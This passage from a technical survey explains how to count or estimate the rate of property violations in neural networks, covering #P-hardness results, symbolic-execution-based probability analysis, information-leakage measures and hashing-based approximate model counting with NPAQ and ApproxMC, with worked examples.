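A wrong estimate can make the procedure miss a satisfying assignment, but the final check rules out a false "yes". RP is the class of problems with a polynomial-time randomized algorithm that never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it with probability at least one half. If the error probability of each estimate were set low enough, 3SAT would belong to RP, and so would all of NP. This is the argument behind Baluta and colleagues' remark that no such scheme can exist unless NP = RP. The argument holds for any ε because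 even an estimate off by a factor of a million distinguishes zero from non-zero.

Counting violating inputs can be hard even when finding one is easy. Setting every variable to true satisfies any formula with two variables per clause and no negations, such as (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), so the corresponding network has an obvious violating input. Valiant showed that counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is still #P-complete. The count equals the number of independent sets (sets of vertices with no edge between them) in a graph with one edge per clause. Allan Sly proved in 2010 that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute even a relative-error approximation of this number unless NP = RP.

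This is consistent with sampling needing little computation, because keeping the additive error small is a much weaker requirement. For example, a formula with 50 variables and a single satisfying assignment gives a network with a violation rate of 2^−50, or about 10^−15. An estimate of 0 is within a tolerance of 0.01, and the 26,492 samples from the Hoeffding formula are enough to obtain it. But distinguishing this network from one without violations takes on the order of 10^15 samples.

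The same contrast explains why PROVERO needs a margin above its threshold. Deciding exactly whether the rate is above 1/2 is PP-hard, because the rate may exceed 1/2 by a single input out of 2^n, and the margin removes such cases.

### Volume

When the inputs are continuous, the violation rate is a ratio of volumes, and exact volume is hard even for very simple shapes. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the volume of a polytope, a bounded region cut out by linear inequalities, is #P-hard. It remains so for a cube cut by a single plane. For positive weights a1, …, an, the part of the unit cube where a1·x1 + … + an·xn ≤ b has volume

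(1 / (n!·a1·…·an)) · Σ (−1)^|S| · max(0, b − a(S))^n,

where the sum runs over all 2^n subsets S of the inputs, and a(S) is the total weight of the inputs in S. In two dimensions with weights 1 and 2 and b = 2, this gives (4 − 1)/4 = 3/4. With 50 inputs the sum has about 10^15 terms, and by Dyer and Frieze's theorem no shortcut works for all weights unless every #P problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

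If a network has no hidden units, its violating set is the part of a cube on one side of a plane. To decide whether this set is empty, it is enough to set each input to whichever of its limits raises the output most and check whether the output crosses the threshold. Sälzer and Lange show more generally that deciding takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU units is bounded. Computing the exact volume of the violating set is hard even with no ReLU units.

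Approximating the volume is easier. Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan found a randomized algorithm that uses random walks inside any convex body to approximate its volume to within a factor of 1 + ε, in time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The algorithm applies to the cut cube, so a linear network's rate is hard to compute exactly but feasible to approximate with small relative error, however small the rate is.

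Networks with hidden units lose this advantage because their violating sets are generally not convex. Within one activation region the network is linear, so the violating part of that region is a polytope and the algorithm works on it. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Convexity can also depend on whether one measures the violating set or the safe set. In the running example the violating set is convex, but the safe set is not, because (0, 0.9) and (1, 0.4) are both safe while the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.65), is a violation.

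A modified version of the two-clause network shows that the loss is unavoidable. The six isolated violations of N' have no volume, so that construction is useless here. Instead, pass each input through a steep ramp before it enters the clauses:

s(x) = ReLU(K(x − 1/2) + 1/2) − ReLU(K(x − 1/2) − 1/2).

This function is 0 below 1/2 and 1 above it, except on a strip of width 1/K around 1/2, where it rises from 0 to 1. Outside the strips, the network's output at any point of the cube is the same as at the binary input obtained by rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1, so each satisfying assignment contributes almost 1/8 of the volume. With K = 96, the three strips take up at most 1/32 of the cube. The violation rate is then within 1/32 of 6/8, and rounding it to the nearest eighth gives the number of satisfying assignments, which is six.

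For n variables, K = n·2^(n+2) also works and is still short enough to write down, with roughly n binary digits. Computing the exact violating volume is therefore #P-hard for these networks as well. A relative-error approximation would again imply NP = RP. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, only the strips can contain violations, and the rate is at most a quarter of 2^−n. If it has at least one, the rate is at least three quarters of 2^−n, so an estimate with relative error 0.5 separates the two cases.

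### One input and three units per layer

So far, formulas with n variables have produced networks with n inputs, and larger formulas have produced more hidden units per layer. Narrow networks with few inputs might still be easier. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (6 October 2026), Bournez, Cohen and colleagues study networks with a single input between 0 and 1, a small fixed number of units in every hidden layer (the width), and any number of layers.

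A true/false assignment to all the variables can be encoded in the digits of one number. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for true and 3 for false, so with two variables, (true, false) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Ordinary binary digits would not work because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, and the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. Using only 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the valid codes, where the digit value the network extracts can change continuously from one to the other. The network extracts the digits one at a time, layer after layer, and records which clauses have failed. Its output is 0 exactly when every clause holds.

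Bournez and colleagues work through the formula (y1 or not y2) and (not y1 or y2), with clauses of two for brevity. The four codes and the outputs that follow from their construction are:

| y1, y2 | Input x | Output |
|---|---|---|
| true, true | 5/16 | 0 |
| true, false | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| false, true | 13/16 | 3/16 |
| false, false | 15/16 | 0 |

The two zeros are the two satisfying assignments. Since the match is one to one for every formula, counting the zeros among the 2^n codes is #P-complete at width 3. Deciding whether more than half of the codes are zeros is PP-complete. At width 1, deciding whether a zero exists takes polynomial time, because the network's output is monotonic in x. The decision problem at width 2 is open.

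The restriction to valid codes matters because a real input that is not a code could also produce a 0. Bournez and colleagues add a filter to handle such inputs, which requires a fourth unit per layer. With the filter, deciding whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a 0 is NP-complete. But the filter can map several inputs to the same code, so the zeros no longer match the satisfying assignments one to one. Whether counting and majority stay as hard over all real inputs is an open problem.

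The hardness comes from depth, because each extra layer can multiply the number of linear pieces, even when the network has only one input variable. If the depth and the number of input variables are both fixed, the number of pieces is at most polynomial in the width, and adding up their volumes takes polynomial time, but the exponent can be too large for this to be practical. A layer of 50 units can cut a five-dimensional region into at most 2,369,936 parts, so the six layers of an ACAS Xu network give an upper bound of about 10^38 activation regions. Real networks have far fewer, and the methods that add up regions depend on that.

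### Optimizing over counts, and counting regions

Some tasks need a count at every step of a search. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) analyse one in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*. Given a classifier with binary inputs and one particular input, the task is to decide whether some set of at most k input bits largely determines the output, meaning that the output stays the same with probability at least δ when those bits are fixed and the rest are random. They prove that this problem is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time with a PP oracle. Here the certificate is the set of bits, and the oracle is used to decide whether the probability reaches δ.

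A relaxed version of the problem lets the checker ignore probabilities between δ − γ and δ. Sampling can then replace the exact PP check, as it does with PROVERO's margin, but the search over sets remains. Even then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a set whose size is reasonably close to the minimum. A similar difficulty may arise when an engineer searches for the change to a network that most lowers its violation rate, since each candidate needs a new count.

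Other work counts the linear regions of a ReLU network, often to measure how complicated a function the network can represent. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, compare the definitions of a region in use. They prove that counting regions is NP-hard or #P-hard, depending on the definition, even with one hidden layer, and that approximating the number is also hard with two or more. The number of regions does not depend on the property, so it does not determine the violation rate. The running example has four activation regions whether the property is "N is at most 0" or "N is at most −2", but the violation rate is 3/8 for the first property and 1 for the second. The number of regions matters for counting violations only because it affects the running time of methods that visit regions one by one.

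## Counting path by path: the method taken from program analysis

Program analysts could count a program's failing inputs exactly before anyone tried to do the same for neural networks. Their method groups the inputs by the path they take through the code, counts the inputs in each group, and adds up the counts for the groups that end in failure. It carries over to ReLU networks because each ReLU unit works like an if-statement.

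### From paths to counts

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. Păsăreanu, in *Symbolic Execution and Probabilistic Reasoning*, traces the technique to two 1976 papers, one by King and one by Clarke. At an assignment, the tool records the new value as an expression in the inputs. At an if-statement, the execution splits in two, and each branch adds its side of the condition to a list of constraints called the path condition. A solver checks whether any input satisfies the constraints, and the tool drops branches that no input can reach. When a path ends, its path condition describes exactly the inputs that follow that path.

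*Probabilistic Symbolic Execution* (Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser, 2012) counts the inputs that follow each path through a program, instead of only checking with a solver whether any exist. It extends Symbolic PathFinder, a symbolic execution tool for Java, with calls to LattE, a program that counts the whole-number points in a polytope. If all inputs are equally likely, the count divided by the total number of inputs is the probability that the program takes that path.

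A small program from Visser's slides, also titled *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, shows the arithmetic. It takes two whole numbers x and y, each from 0 to 99. It runs block S0 if y = 10x and block S1 otherwise. Then it runs S2 if x > 3 and y > 10, and S3 otherwise. Suppose S3 contains a fault that makes every run through it fail.

| Path | Path condition | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0, S2 | y = 10x, x > 3, y > 10 | 6 | success |
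| S0, S3 | y = 10x, not (x > 3 and y > 10) | 4 | failure |
| S1, S2 | y ≠ 10x, x > 3, y > 10 | 8,538 | success |
| S1, S3 | y ≠ 10x, not (x > 3 and y > 10) | 1,452 | failure |

A polytope counter accepts only an "and" of linear equations and inequalities, so the "or" in the last row's negated condition must be split into x ≤ 3 (400 inputs) and x > 3 with y ≤ 10 (1,056 inputs). Of these 1,456 inputs, 4 have y = 10x, and subtracting them leaves 1,452. The failure probability is (4 + 1,452)/10,000, or 14.56%. The four counts add up to 10,000, as they should if every input is counted exactly once.

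Subtraction takes a lot of computation when a path has many "not equal" conditions. With n of them, the counter may have to measure up to 2^n combinations of the excluded cases.

Adding the counts is correct because each input follows only one complete path. Adding the probabilities of the routes to a particular line can give too high a total, since one run may reach the line twice. Geldenhuys and colleagues give an example with x from 0 to 9, in which a program calls a function once and then again if x < 6. The function reaches the target line when x < 5. Each route to the line has probability 0.5, so the sum is 1, but only half of the inputs reach it. They report the sum for their larger programs because the correct figure would take too many counts, and they note that the sum and the correct figure usually agreed.

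### Rare paths and a misplaced comparison

Exact counts are most useful for events that random tests almost never trigger. Geldenhuys and colleagues give the example of a short function that classifies a triangle by its three side lengths. If each side is a whole number from −1,000 to 1,000, only 1,000 of the roughly 8 billion inputs are equilateral triangles. Random testing would need about 8 million runs on average to find one.

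They also compared four versions of the function on sides from 0 to 2^30. Two correct versions classified 49.9% of inputs as scalene, while their own version classified 16.7% as scalene. A likely cause is a reversed comparison in the printed code, which makes the function reject a triangle when a + c ≥ b, including the ordinary triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. The inputs it accepts as scalene all have a + c < b, which is true of one sixth of inputs and so matches the 16.7%. Their own description of the bug, an integer overflow, can't explain the gap, because with these limits adding two sides overflows only if both are exactly 2^30.

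Three shortcuts keep the number of counts manageable. The tool counts only one side of each branch and gets the other by subtraction. It also "slices" the path condition, keeping only the constraints linked to the new branch by shared variables, either directly or through other constraints. It stores each count and reuses it whenever the same system of inequalities recurs, even with different variable names. For a heap data structure and sequences of four operations, the analysis took 57 seconds. It took 84 seconds without stored counts and 414 seconds without slicing.

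### Paths left unexplored

A loop can produce infinitely many paths, so a symbolic execution tool has to stop at some depth. Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser (2013), in *Reliability Analysis in Symbolic Pathfinder*, sort paths into success, failure and "grey", which means that the tool stopped before the path ended. If F is the total probability of the failure paths and G that of the grey paths, then

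F ≤ failure probability ≤ F + G.

These bounds hold with certainty. Filieri and colleagues use "confidence" for 1 − G, which is a share of the inputs and is unrelated to the statistical confidence 1 − δ of a sampling method.

Their example is a simplified controller that moves an aircraft's flap towards a requested position while wind pushes it off course. A run fails if the flap leaves its permitted range. Their figures for weak wind give the following bounds:

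| Exploration depth | Grey share | Bounds on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.4% | 27.9% to 40.3% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 32.4% to 34.6% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 32.7% to 34.3% |
| 70 | 1.1% | 33.0% to 34.1% |

At depth 500 the bounds are the same as at depth 70. For some inputs the wind keeps the flap from ever reaching its goal, so the loop never ends and no depth limit is high enough.

The wind also shows how to handle inputs that aren't equally likely. The user divides the inputs into scenarios c1, c2, … and gives each a probability p1, p2, …. A path condition A then has probability

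Σ p_j · #(A and c_j) / #(c_j),

where # is the number of inputs that satisfy a condition. Every scenario needs its own count, but the tool can reuse much of the work. With strong wind, the bounds at depth 70 rise to between 42.0% and 44.2%.

The largest program in the study is a Java model of NASA software that decides whether to abort a launch. It has 36 inputs and about 1,400 lines of code. In 8 seconds, symbolic execution found 3,754 paths, 432 of which end in an abort. Computing the probabilities took another 6 seconds. With uniformly distributed inputs, the probability of an abort is 1.8 × 10^−8, or one in 55 million. Sampling would need billions of runs to estimate such a rate well. The probability is exact for the input ranges used, but it doesn't predict how often real launches would abort, because Filieri and colleagues took some of the ranges from simulation data and widened them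 to make the analysis more likely to include failures.

When there are too many paths to explore, *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, by Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues, samples them at random. *Q-KLEE*, a more recent tool for ordinary programs, prunes redundant paths and updates earlier counts instead of starting again.

### Counting what a program reveals

The field of quantitative information flow uses the same kind of counting to measure how much a program reveals about a secret. Păsăreanu (2018) presents analyzing the reliability of an aircraft controller and the leakage of sensitive data as two uses of one technique. The analyst adds up the inputs that lead to failure for reliability, and counts the secrets consistent with each output an attacker might see for leakage.

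For example, an attacker enters one guess into a program that checks a four-digit PIN, and all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. The answer "correct" is consistent with one PIN and "wrong" with the other 9,999. Two standard measures convert these counts into bits of leakage, and they give very different results.

Shannon leakage is the average reduction in the attacker's uncertainty. If a program has n equally likely secrets and its outputs are consistent with n1, n2, … of them, the leakage is

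log2(n) − Σ (n_i/n) · log2(n_i).

Before the guess, the uncertainty is log2(10,000), or 13.2877 bits. After "wrong" it is still 13.2876 bits, and after "correct" it is zero, but that happens only one time in 10,000. The average reduction is about 0.0015 bits.

Min-entropy leakage compares the attacker's chance of naming the secret in a single try before and after seeing the output. Before, the chance is 1 in 10,000. Afterwards, the attacker names the guessed PIN if the answer was "correct" and any other PIN if it was "wrong". The overall chance of being right is

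(1/10,000) · 1 + (9,999/10,000) · (1/9,999) = 2/10,000.

The chance of guessing the secret in one try has doubled, which counts as 1 bit. For a deterministic program with equally likely secrets, min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A yes-or-no answer therefore leaks log2(2) = 1 bit, even if one answer is much more likely than the other.

Both numbers are correct. Shannon leakage is tiny because the guess almost always fails and then rules out only one PIN. Min-entropy leakage is large because it measures the factor by which the chance of guessing the PIN grows, and that chance doubles even though it remains very small. Three different guesses have four possible outcomes, so their min-entropy leakage is 2 bits in total, not 3. A program that reveals whether the PIN is at least 5,000 has the same min-entropy leakage as a single PIN check, 1 bit. Its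 Shannon leakage is also 1 bit, so only the Shannon measure distinguishes the two programs.

Geoffrey Smith's 2009 paper *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* gives an example where Shannon leakage is misleading. One program prints its 64-bit secret if the secret is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. A second program always prints the last 9 bits of its secret. The Shannon leakage is 8.17 bits for the first and 9 for the second, so the first appears safer. But the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 55 bits unknown. Min-entropy leakage reverses the ranking, at about 61 bits for the first and 9 for the second. Smith therefore proposed min-entropy for cases where the threat is an attacker who guesses the secret in one try.

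Also in 2009, Michael Backes, Boris Köpf and Andrey Rybalchenko automated the counting in *Automatic Discovery and Quantification of Information Leaks*. Their method starts with all secrets in one group, treating them as indistinguishable. A program verifier then searches for two secrets in the same group that produce different outputs, and the method uses each pair it finds to refine the grouping. Once no such pair remains, the method counts the groups and the secrets in each, which is enough to compute either measure.

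### An activation pattern as a path

A ReLU unit computes "if z > 0, output z; otherwise output 0". A path through the network is therefore an activation pattern, the list of which units are active. Its path condition is a set of linear inequalities that describes one activation region. *NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) translates a trained network into Java so that Symbolic PathFinder can analyze it.

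Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, built a counting tool on this idea, SpaceScanner. It uses concolic execution, a mix of "concrete" and "symbolic": the tool runs the network on an actual input and records the constraints that the input satisfies along the way. No solver has to check that the path is possible, because the input itself proves it. In outline, the procedure is:

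1. Run the network on an input and note which units are active.
2. If an earlier input had the same pattern, discard this one.
3. Otherwise, write the pattern as linear inequalities and bound the probability of the region they describe.
4. Add the region's violating part to the lower bound on the violation rate, and subtract its safe part from the upper bound.
5. Repeat until the bounds are close enough or time runs out.

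Unexplored patterns correspond to the grey paths. The bounds are certain from the start and tighten as the tool explores more patterns, so the user can stop it at any time. Converse and colleagues contrast this with statistical methods, which can underestimate the effect of unlikely inputs.

On the running example, N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), a run could go as follows:

| Input | Active units | Area of region | Violating area | Bounds on the violation rate |
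|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 to 1 |
| (1, 0) | second | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | first (seen before) | – | – | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| (1, 0.75) | both | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 to 5/8 |
| (0, 0.5) | neither | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 exactly |

Where both units are active, N simplifies to 2·x2 − 1, so only the part of the region with x2 > 1/2 violates the property. The tool therefore has to treat the output check as one more branch.

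Converse and colleagues used SpaceScanner to analyse fairness, robustness and sensitivity. For robustness, they studied how likely the output of an ACAS Xu network is to stay the same when its inputs are noisy. SpaceScanner took 33 minutes for this analysis, according to Boetius and colleagues, whose own branch-and-bound method took 21 seconds on average.

### Where networks differ from programs

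The main obstacle is the number of patterns. The NASA abort software had 3,754 paths, whereas the upper bound for an ACAS Xu network is about 10^38 activation regions. A small input region has fewer patterns because many units stay on or stay off throughout it.

Exploration also slows down. If the tool draws its inputs at random, the chance that the next input has a new pattern equals the unexplored share of the region. Suppose there are a million equally likely patterns. Reducing the unexplored share to 1% takes about 4.6 million inputs, and the tool has to measure 990,000 polytopes. The resulting bounds are one percentage point apart. Plain sampling gives an interval of the same width with 99% confidence after about 106,000 runs, with no polytopes to measure. The bounds from exploration are certain, but the extra work is worthwhile only if a few large polytopes cover most of the inputs.

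The shortcuts that made program counting fast also lose most of their effect. Slicing works when a branch depends on only a few of the inputs. In a fully connected network, nearly every unit depends on all of them, so there is nothing to slice away. Reusing stored counts helps only when the same inequalities recur. They did in the NASA study, where more than 99.9% of LattE's results were reused, but the units of a trained network rarely share the same weights, so identical systems of inequalities are unlikely.

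Geldenhuys and colleagues also assumed whole-number inputs, for which a count is well defined. Most ReLU networks take continuous inputs, so the tool has to compute volumes instead. Exact methods for counting or computing volumes can handle only a few dimensions. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) puts LattE's limit at around 16 dimensions, or 7 for hard random cases. That is enough for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but not for the 784 pixels of a small image.

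Rounding is another difference. Integer arithmetic is exact unless it overflows, so a path condition over integers can match the running program exactly. A network normally computes in floating point and rounds at every step. Near the border of a region, a unit may be active in the deployed network even though the inequalities imply that its output is zero, so bounds that are certain for the mathematical network can be slightly wrong for the deployed one.

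One advantage of feedforward networks over programs is that they have no loops, so every run ends after a fixed number of steps and the number of patterns is finite. A network's bounds can therefore in principle always close completely, whereas the flap controller's bounds stopped improving at a width of 1.1 percentage points.

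## Approximate counting for binarized networks by random hashing

Counting path by path fails when a network has too many activation regions. In a binarized network, the inputs and units are all bits, so a logical formula can describe the whole network, and violating inputs can instead be counted by model counting (#SAT). NPAQ, a 2019 tool by Baluta and colleagues, translates the network and the property into a CNF formula, then passes it to ApproxMC, which estimates how many assignments satisfy the formula. ApproxMC adds random constraints until only a small part of the solutions is left, counts that part and scales the result up.

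### From a unit to clauses

A unit of a binarized network fires, or outputs 1, when its weighted sum reaches a threshold. Most trained networks shift and rescale the sum first, a step called batch normalization, but this only moves the threshold. In an example from Baluta and colleagues, a unit with three inputs of +1 or −1 fires when

0.8 · (x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0,

which simplifies to x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ −0.87. If we write the inputs as 0 and 1 instead, the condition becomes x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1.065. A sum of whole numbers reaches 1.065 exactly when it reaches 2, so the unit fires when at least two inputs are 1. The real-valued parameters have disappeared without any loss of accuracy.

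A cardinality constraint requires at least k of a list of literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Negative weights fit this form too. Take a unit that fires when x1 + x2 + x3 − x4 ≥ 2, with inputs of 0 or 1. Since −x4 equals (not x4) − 1, the condition is the same as

x1 + x2 + x3 + (not x4) ≥ 3.

The unit fires when at least three of its four literals are true. One input makes all four true and four make exactly three true, so the unit fires on 5 of its 16 inputs.

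The constraint still has to become clauses. At least three of four literals are true exactly when every pair of them contains a true one, which takes six clauses, one for each pair. This method is impractical for larger units. If a unit has 100 inputs and fires when at least 51 of them are 1, the method needs a clause for every set of 50 inputs, or about 10^29 clauses. NPAQ instead encodes a sorting circuit, which moves the 1s to the front of the list. A unit that needs at least k 1s to fire does so if the bit in position k is 1 after sorting. For n inputs this takes on the order of n·log²(k) clauses, but it adds a new variable for every intermediate result in the circuit.

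### Helper variables and the count

These helper variables do not affect whether a solution exists, so a decision verifier can ignore them, but they can change a counter's result. If one helper is free to be true or false, every satisfying input appears twice among the formula's solutions, and the count for the four-input unit rises from 5 to 10.

This happens in practice with a comparator, the basic part of a sorting circuit, which Baluta and colleagues give as an example. It has inputs x1 and x3 and outputs y1 and y2. Output y2 can be 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the formula expresses x1 + x3 ≥ 2 by requiring y2 to be 1. Nothing then fixes y1, so the formula has two solutions, although only the input (1, 1) meets the condition. Dividing by two would give the right count here but not in general, because the number of free helper variables can differ from one input to the next.

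The remedy is a property that Baluta and colleagues call equi-witnessability. An encoding has it if two things hold:

- Every solution of the original condition becomes a solution of the formula for at least one choice of helper values.
- Every solution of the formula becomes a solution of the original condition when the helpers are dropped.

The original count then equals the number of different input assignments among the formula's solutions. Counting these is called projected model counting, and the input bits are the projection set. The comparator's two solutions agree on x1 and x3, so they count as one. Baluta and colleagues also prove that joining such encodings with "and" preserves equi-witnessability, as long as the encodings share no helpers. NPAQ can therefore translate a network one unit at a time.

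Projection removes duplicates, but it can't fix an encoding that allows a unit to have the wrong output. Suppose the variable v stands for a hidden unit's output, and the clauses allow v = 1 only when the unit fires but never force v to be 1. The solver may then set v to 0 on an input where the unit fires. Later layers would use this wrong value, and a safe input could be counted as a violation, which breaks the second requirement. The encoding must therefore make v true if and only if the unit fires, so that the input bits determine the output of every unit.

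### Writing the property

For robustness, the formula has to pick out inputs that are close to a given image but receive a different label. Since the image is fixed, the condition that bit j has flipped is a literal, x_j if the original bit is 0 and not x_j if it is 1. Another cardinality constraint limits the number of flips, or Hamming distance, to at most k. The label is the output with the highest score, so NPAQ encodes the change of label by comparing the scores in pairs, which takes on the order of s²·n clauses for s labels and n units in the last hidden layer.

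For example, the four-input unit fires on the input (1, 1, 1, 0), where all four literals are true. It still fires if any one bit is flipped, because three literals remain true, but it stops firing if any two are flipped, because only two remain true. So there are no violating inputs within distance 1, and 6 of the 11 inputs within distance 2 are violating.

A trojan query fixes the pixels of the attacker's pattern and requires the attacker's chosen label. A fairness query needs two copies of the network that share every input bit except those of the sensitive feature, which roughly doubles the size of the formula.

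### Splitting the solutions at random

*A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) introduced ApproxMC. Earlier practical counters for CNF formulas gave a lower bound, an upper bound or no guarantee. ApproxMC relies mainly on XOR constraints, each of which fixes whether the number of 1s among some chosen variables is even or odd. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) traces this use of XORs to Valiant's work on formulas with a single solution.

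To draw a random XOR constraint, the program flips a coin for each input bit to decide whether to include it, then flips one more to choose even or odd. On average, half of the solutions satisfy the constraint. In the current version, as Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, the procedure is:

1. Find solutions one at a time with a SAT solver, adding a clause after each to forbid the same input bits. If they run out before reaching a threshold, return the exact count.
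2. Otherwise, draw a list of random XOR constraints and find the smallest m for which the first m constraints leave fewer solutions than the threshold. The remaining solutions form a "cell".
3. Count the c solutions in the cell and record the estimate c · 2^m.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new constraints, and return the median of the estimates.

The four-input unit has so few solutions that ApproxMC would return exactly 5 at step 1. But it is a convenient case for checking step 3 by hand. The constraint x1 XOR x4 = 0 requires x1 and x4 to be equal. Two of the five solutions survive, (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and the estimate is 2 · 2 = 4. With the opposite parity, the other three survive and the estimate is 6. The 16 possible sets of variables and two parities give 32 equally likely constraints in all:

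| Solutions left | Estimate | Number of constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 |

The 32 estimates average exactly 5, and 25 of them are within a factor of 1.8 of 5. Tan and colleagues give a slightly larger example with 10 variables and 180 solutions, for which ApproxMC returned 184.

### Why pairs of solutions are enough

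Suppose the formula has M solutions. After m random constraints, the average cell size is μ = M/2^m. The estimate is good if the actual cell size is close to μ, so its reliability depends on how much cell sizes vary. The usual measure is the variance, which is determined by how likely each pair of solutions is to fall in the cell together.

Two different inputs differ in at least one bit. The coin flip for that bit determines whether a constraint gives the two inputs the same parity or opposite parities, so these cases are equally likely. Another coin flip determines whether the constraint requires even or odd parity. Together, the flips mean that each input satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2 and both do with probability 1/4. This pairwise independence implies that the variance of the cell size is at most μ. In the table above, the variance is 1.25 and μ is 2.5.

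Larger groups of solutions need not be independent. For example, the parities of any three of the inputs 000, 011, 101 and 110 determine the parity of the fourth. This doesn't affect the variance, which depends only on pairs of solutions. *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014) states that any pairwise independent way of splitting the inputs can replace XOR constraints.

Chebyshev's inequality turns the variance into an error probability. The chance that a cell's size differs from μ by at least μ·ε/(1 + ε) is at most

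(1 + 1/ε)² / μ.

The average cell therefore has to be several times larger than (1 + 1/ε)², and ApproxMC sets its threshold accordingly:

threshold = 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)².

For ε = 0.8 the formula gives about 72, and Tan and colleagues' example uses 73. For ε = 0.1 it gives about 1,300, so a more precise answer requires the solver to list many more solutions.

With this threshold, μ is more than 4.92 · (1 + 1/ε)² at a suitable value of m, and the cell gives a misleading estimate with probability at most 1/4.92, about 20%. The program may also stop at a smaller m because it finds an unusually small cell, which adds at most 16% to the probability of failure. Each round therefore fails with probability at most 36%.

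Taking the median reduces this risk. The median of nine estimates can be wrong only if at least five of them are wrong. If each round fails with probability 0.36, the chance of this is 19%. With seven rounds the probability would be 22%, so nine are needed for δ = 0.2. An average would be less reliable, because one round that stops at the wrong m can be off by a large factor.

The reported count is within a factor of 1 + ε of M with confidence 1 − δ. At NPAQ's default settings of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, it is within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence.

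The guarantee is the same however rare the violations are. If a million of the 2^100 possible inputs violate the property, the rate is about 10^−24, and random sampling will almost certainly never find one. ApproxMC needs about 14 XOR constraints to reduce the million to a small cell. But the method relies on the SAT solver to find solutions and to prove that none are left, and because the problem is #P-hard, some networks will be too hard for the solver.

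### What NPAQ measured

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. Some networks classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, and others used 66 bits of census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The tests produced 1,056 formulas, each with a limit of 24 hours on one processor core. NPAQ solved 93.2% of them in the first 12 hours and 97.1% within the full limit.

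For robustness, they chose 30 test images and counted the altered versions that received a different label:

| Units in hidden layers | Test accuracy | Label changed, up to 2 flips | Label changed, 5 flips | Timeouts at 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 22.27% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 27.91% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 24.04% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 38.70% | 17 |

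The most accurate network appears to be the least robust at five flips, but NPAQ finished only 13 of that network's 30 images, and the other 17 might have changed the average.

They also examined adversarial training, which retrains a network on inputs designed to fool it. Earlier work had suggested that plain binarized networks might be more robust than retrained ones. NPAQ's counts supported this in 11 of 16 comparisons, all with at most two flipped bits, but this is weak evidence. Each count may be off by a factor of 1.8, so two counts must differ by a factor of more than 3.24 for the guarantee to distinguish them, and none of the 16 pairs differs by even a factor of 2. The counts could also easily have been computed exactly, since a 100-bit image has only 5,051 versions with at most two flipped bits.

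For trojan attacks, Baluta and colleagues trained 20 compromised networks and examined each at three stages of training. At each stage, they measured the share of images that received the attacker's label, both among test images containing the trojan pattern and among all 2^96 possible images containing it. One network gave the attacker's label to 77.7% of the patterned test images but to only 0.19% of all patterned images. For half of the 20 networks, the stage at which the attack was most successful depended on which measure was used. They conclude that success on a test set is a poor guide to behavior on inputs outside it. However, nearly all of the 2^96 images look like random noise, so an attacker who wants to misclassify real digits would care more about the test set.

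In the fairness study, the prediction stayed the same for 81% of inputs on average when only marital status, gender or race changed. According to the table of results, changing "married" to "divorced" lowered the predicted income for 11–22% of inputs and raised it for at most 4.4%, but the paper's text gives the opposite direction. The effect of gender varied between networks. In the network with a single layer of 100 units, changing "female" to "male" raised the prediction for 9.13% of inputs and lowered it for 2.07%. In the largest network, the same change raised it for 5.84% and lowered it for 10.19%. All combinations of features count equally in these figures, including combinations that no real person has.

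The fairness results also allow a check on accuracy. For each network and feature, NPAQ counted separately how often the prediction stayed the same, rose and fell. The three shares should add up to 100%, and the published figures add up to between 98.4% and 103.1%, so the actual errors were probably a few percent, far below the permitted factor of 1.8. Consistent with this, reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 in three of the fairness queries changed the counts by at most about 10%, but the queries took 11 to 26 times as long.

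Most of these rates are high enough to estimate by random sampling, which is simpler. If the true rate is 20%, 30 samples are enough to estimate it within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence. At 0.15%, the lowest rate in the trojan study, about 4,000 samples would be enough. Hashing's guarantee holds even when the rate is low, but these experiments rarely needed that.

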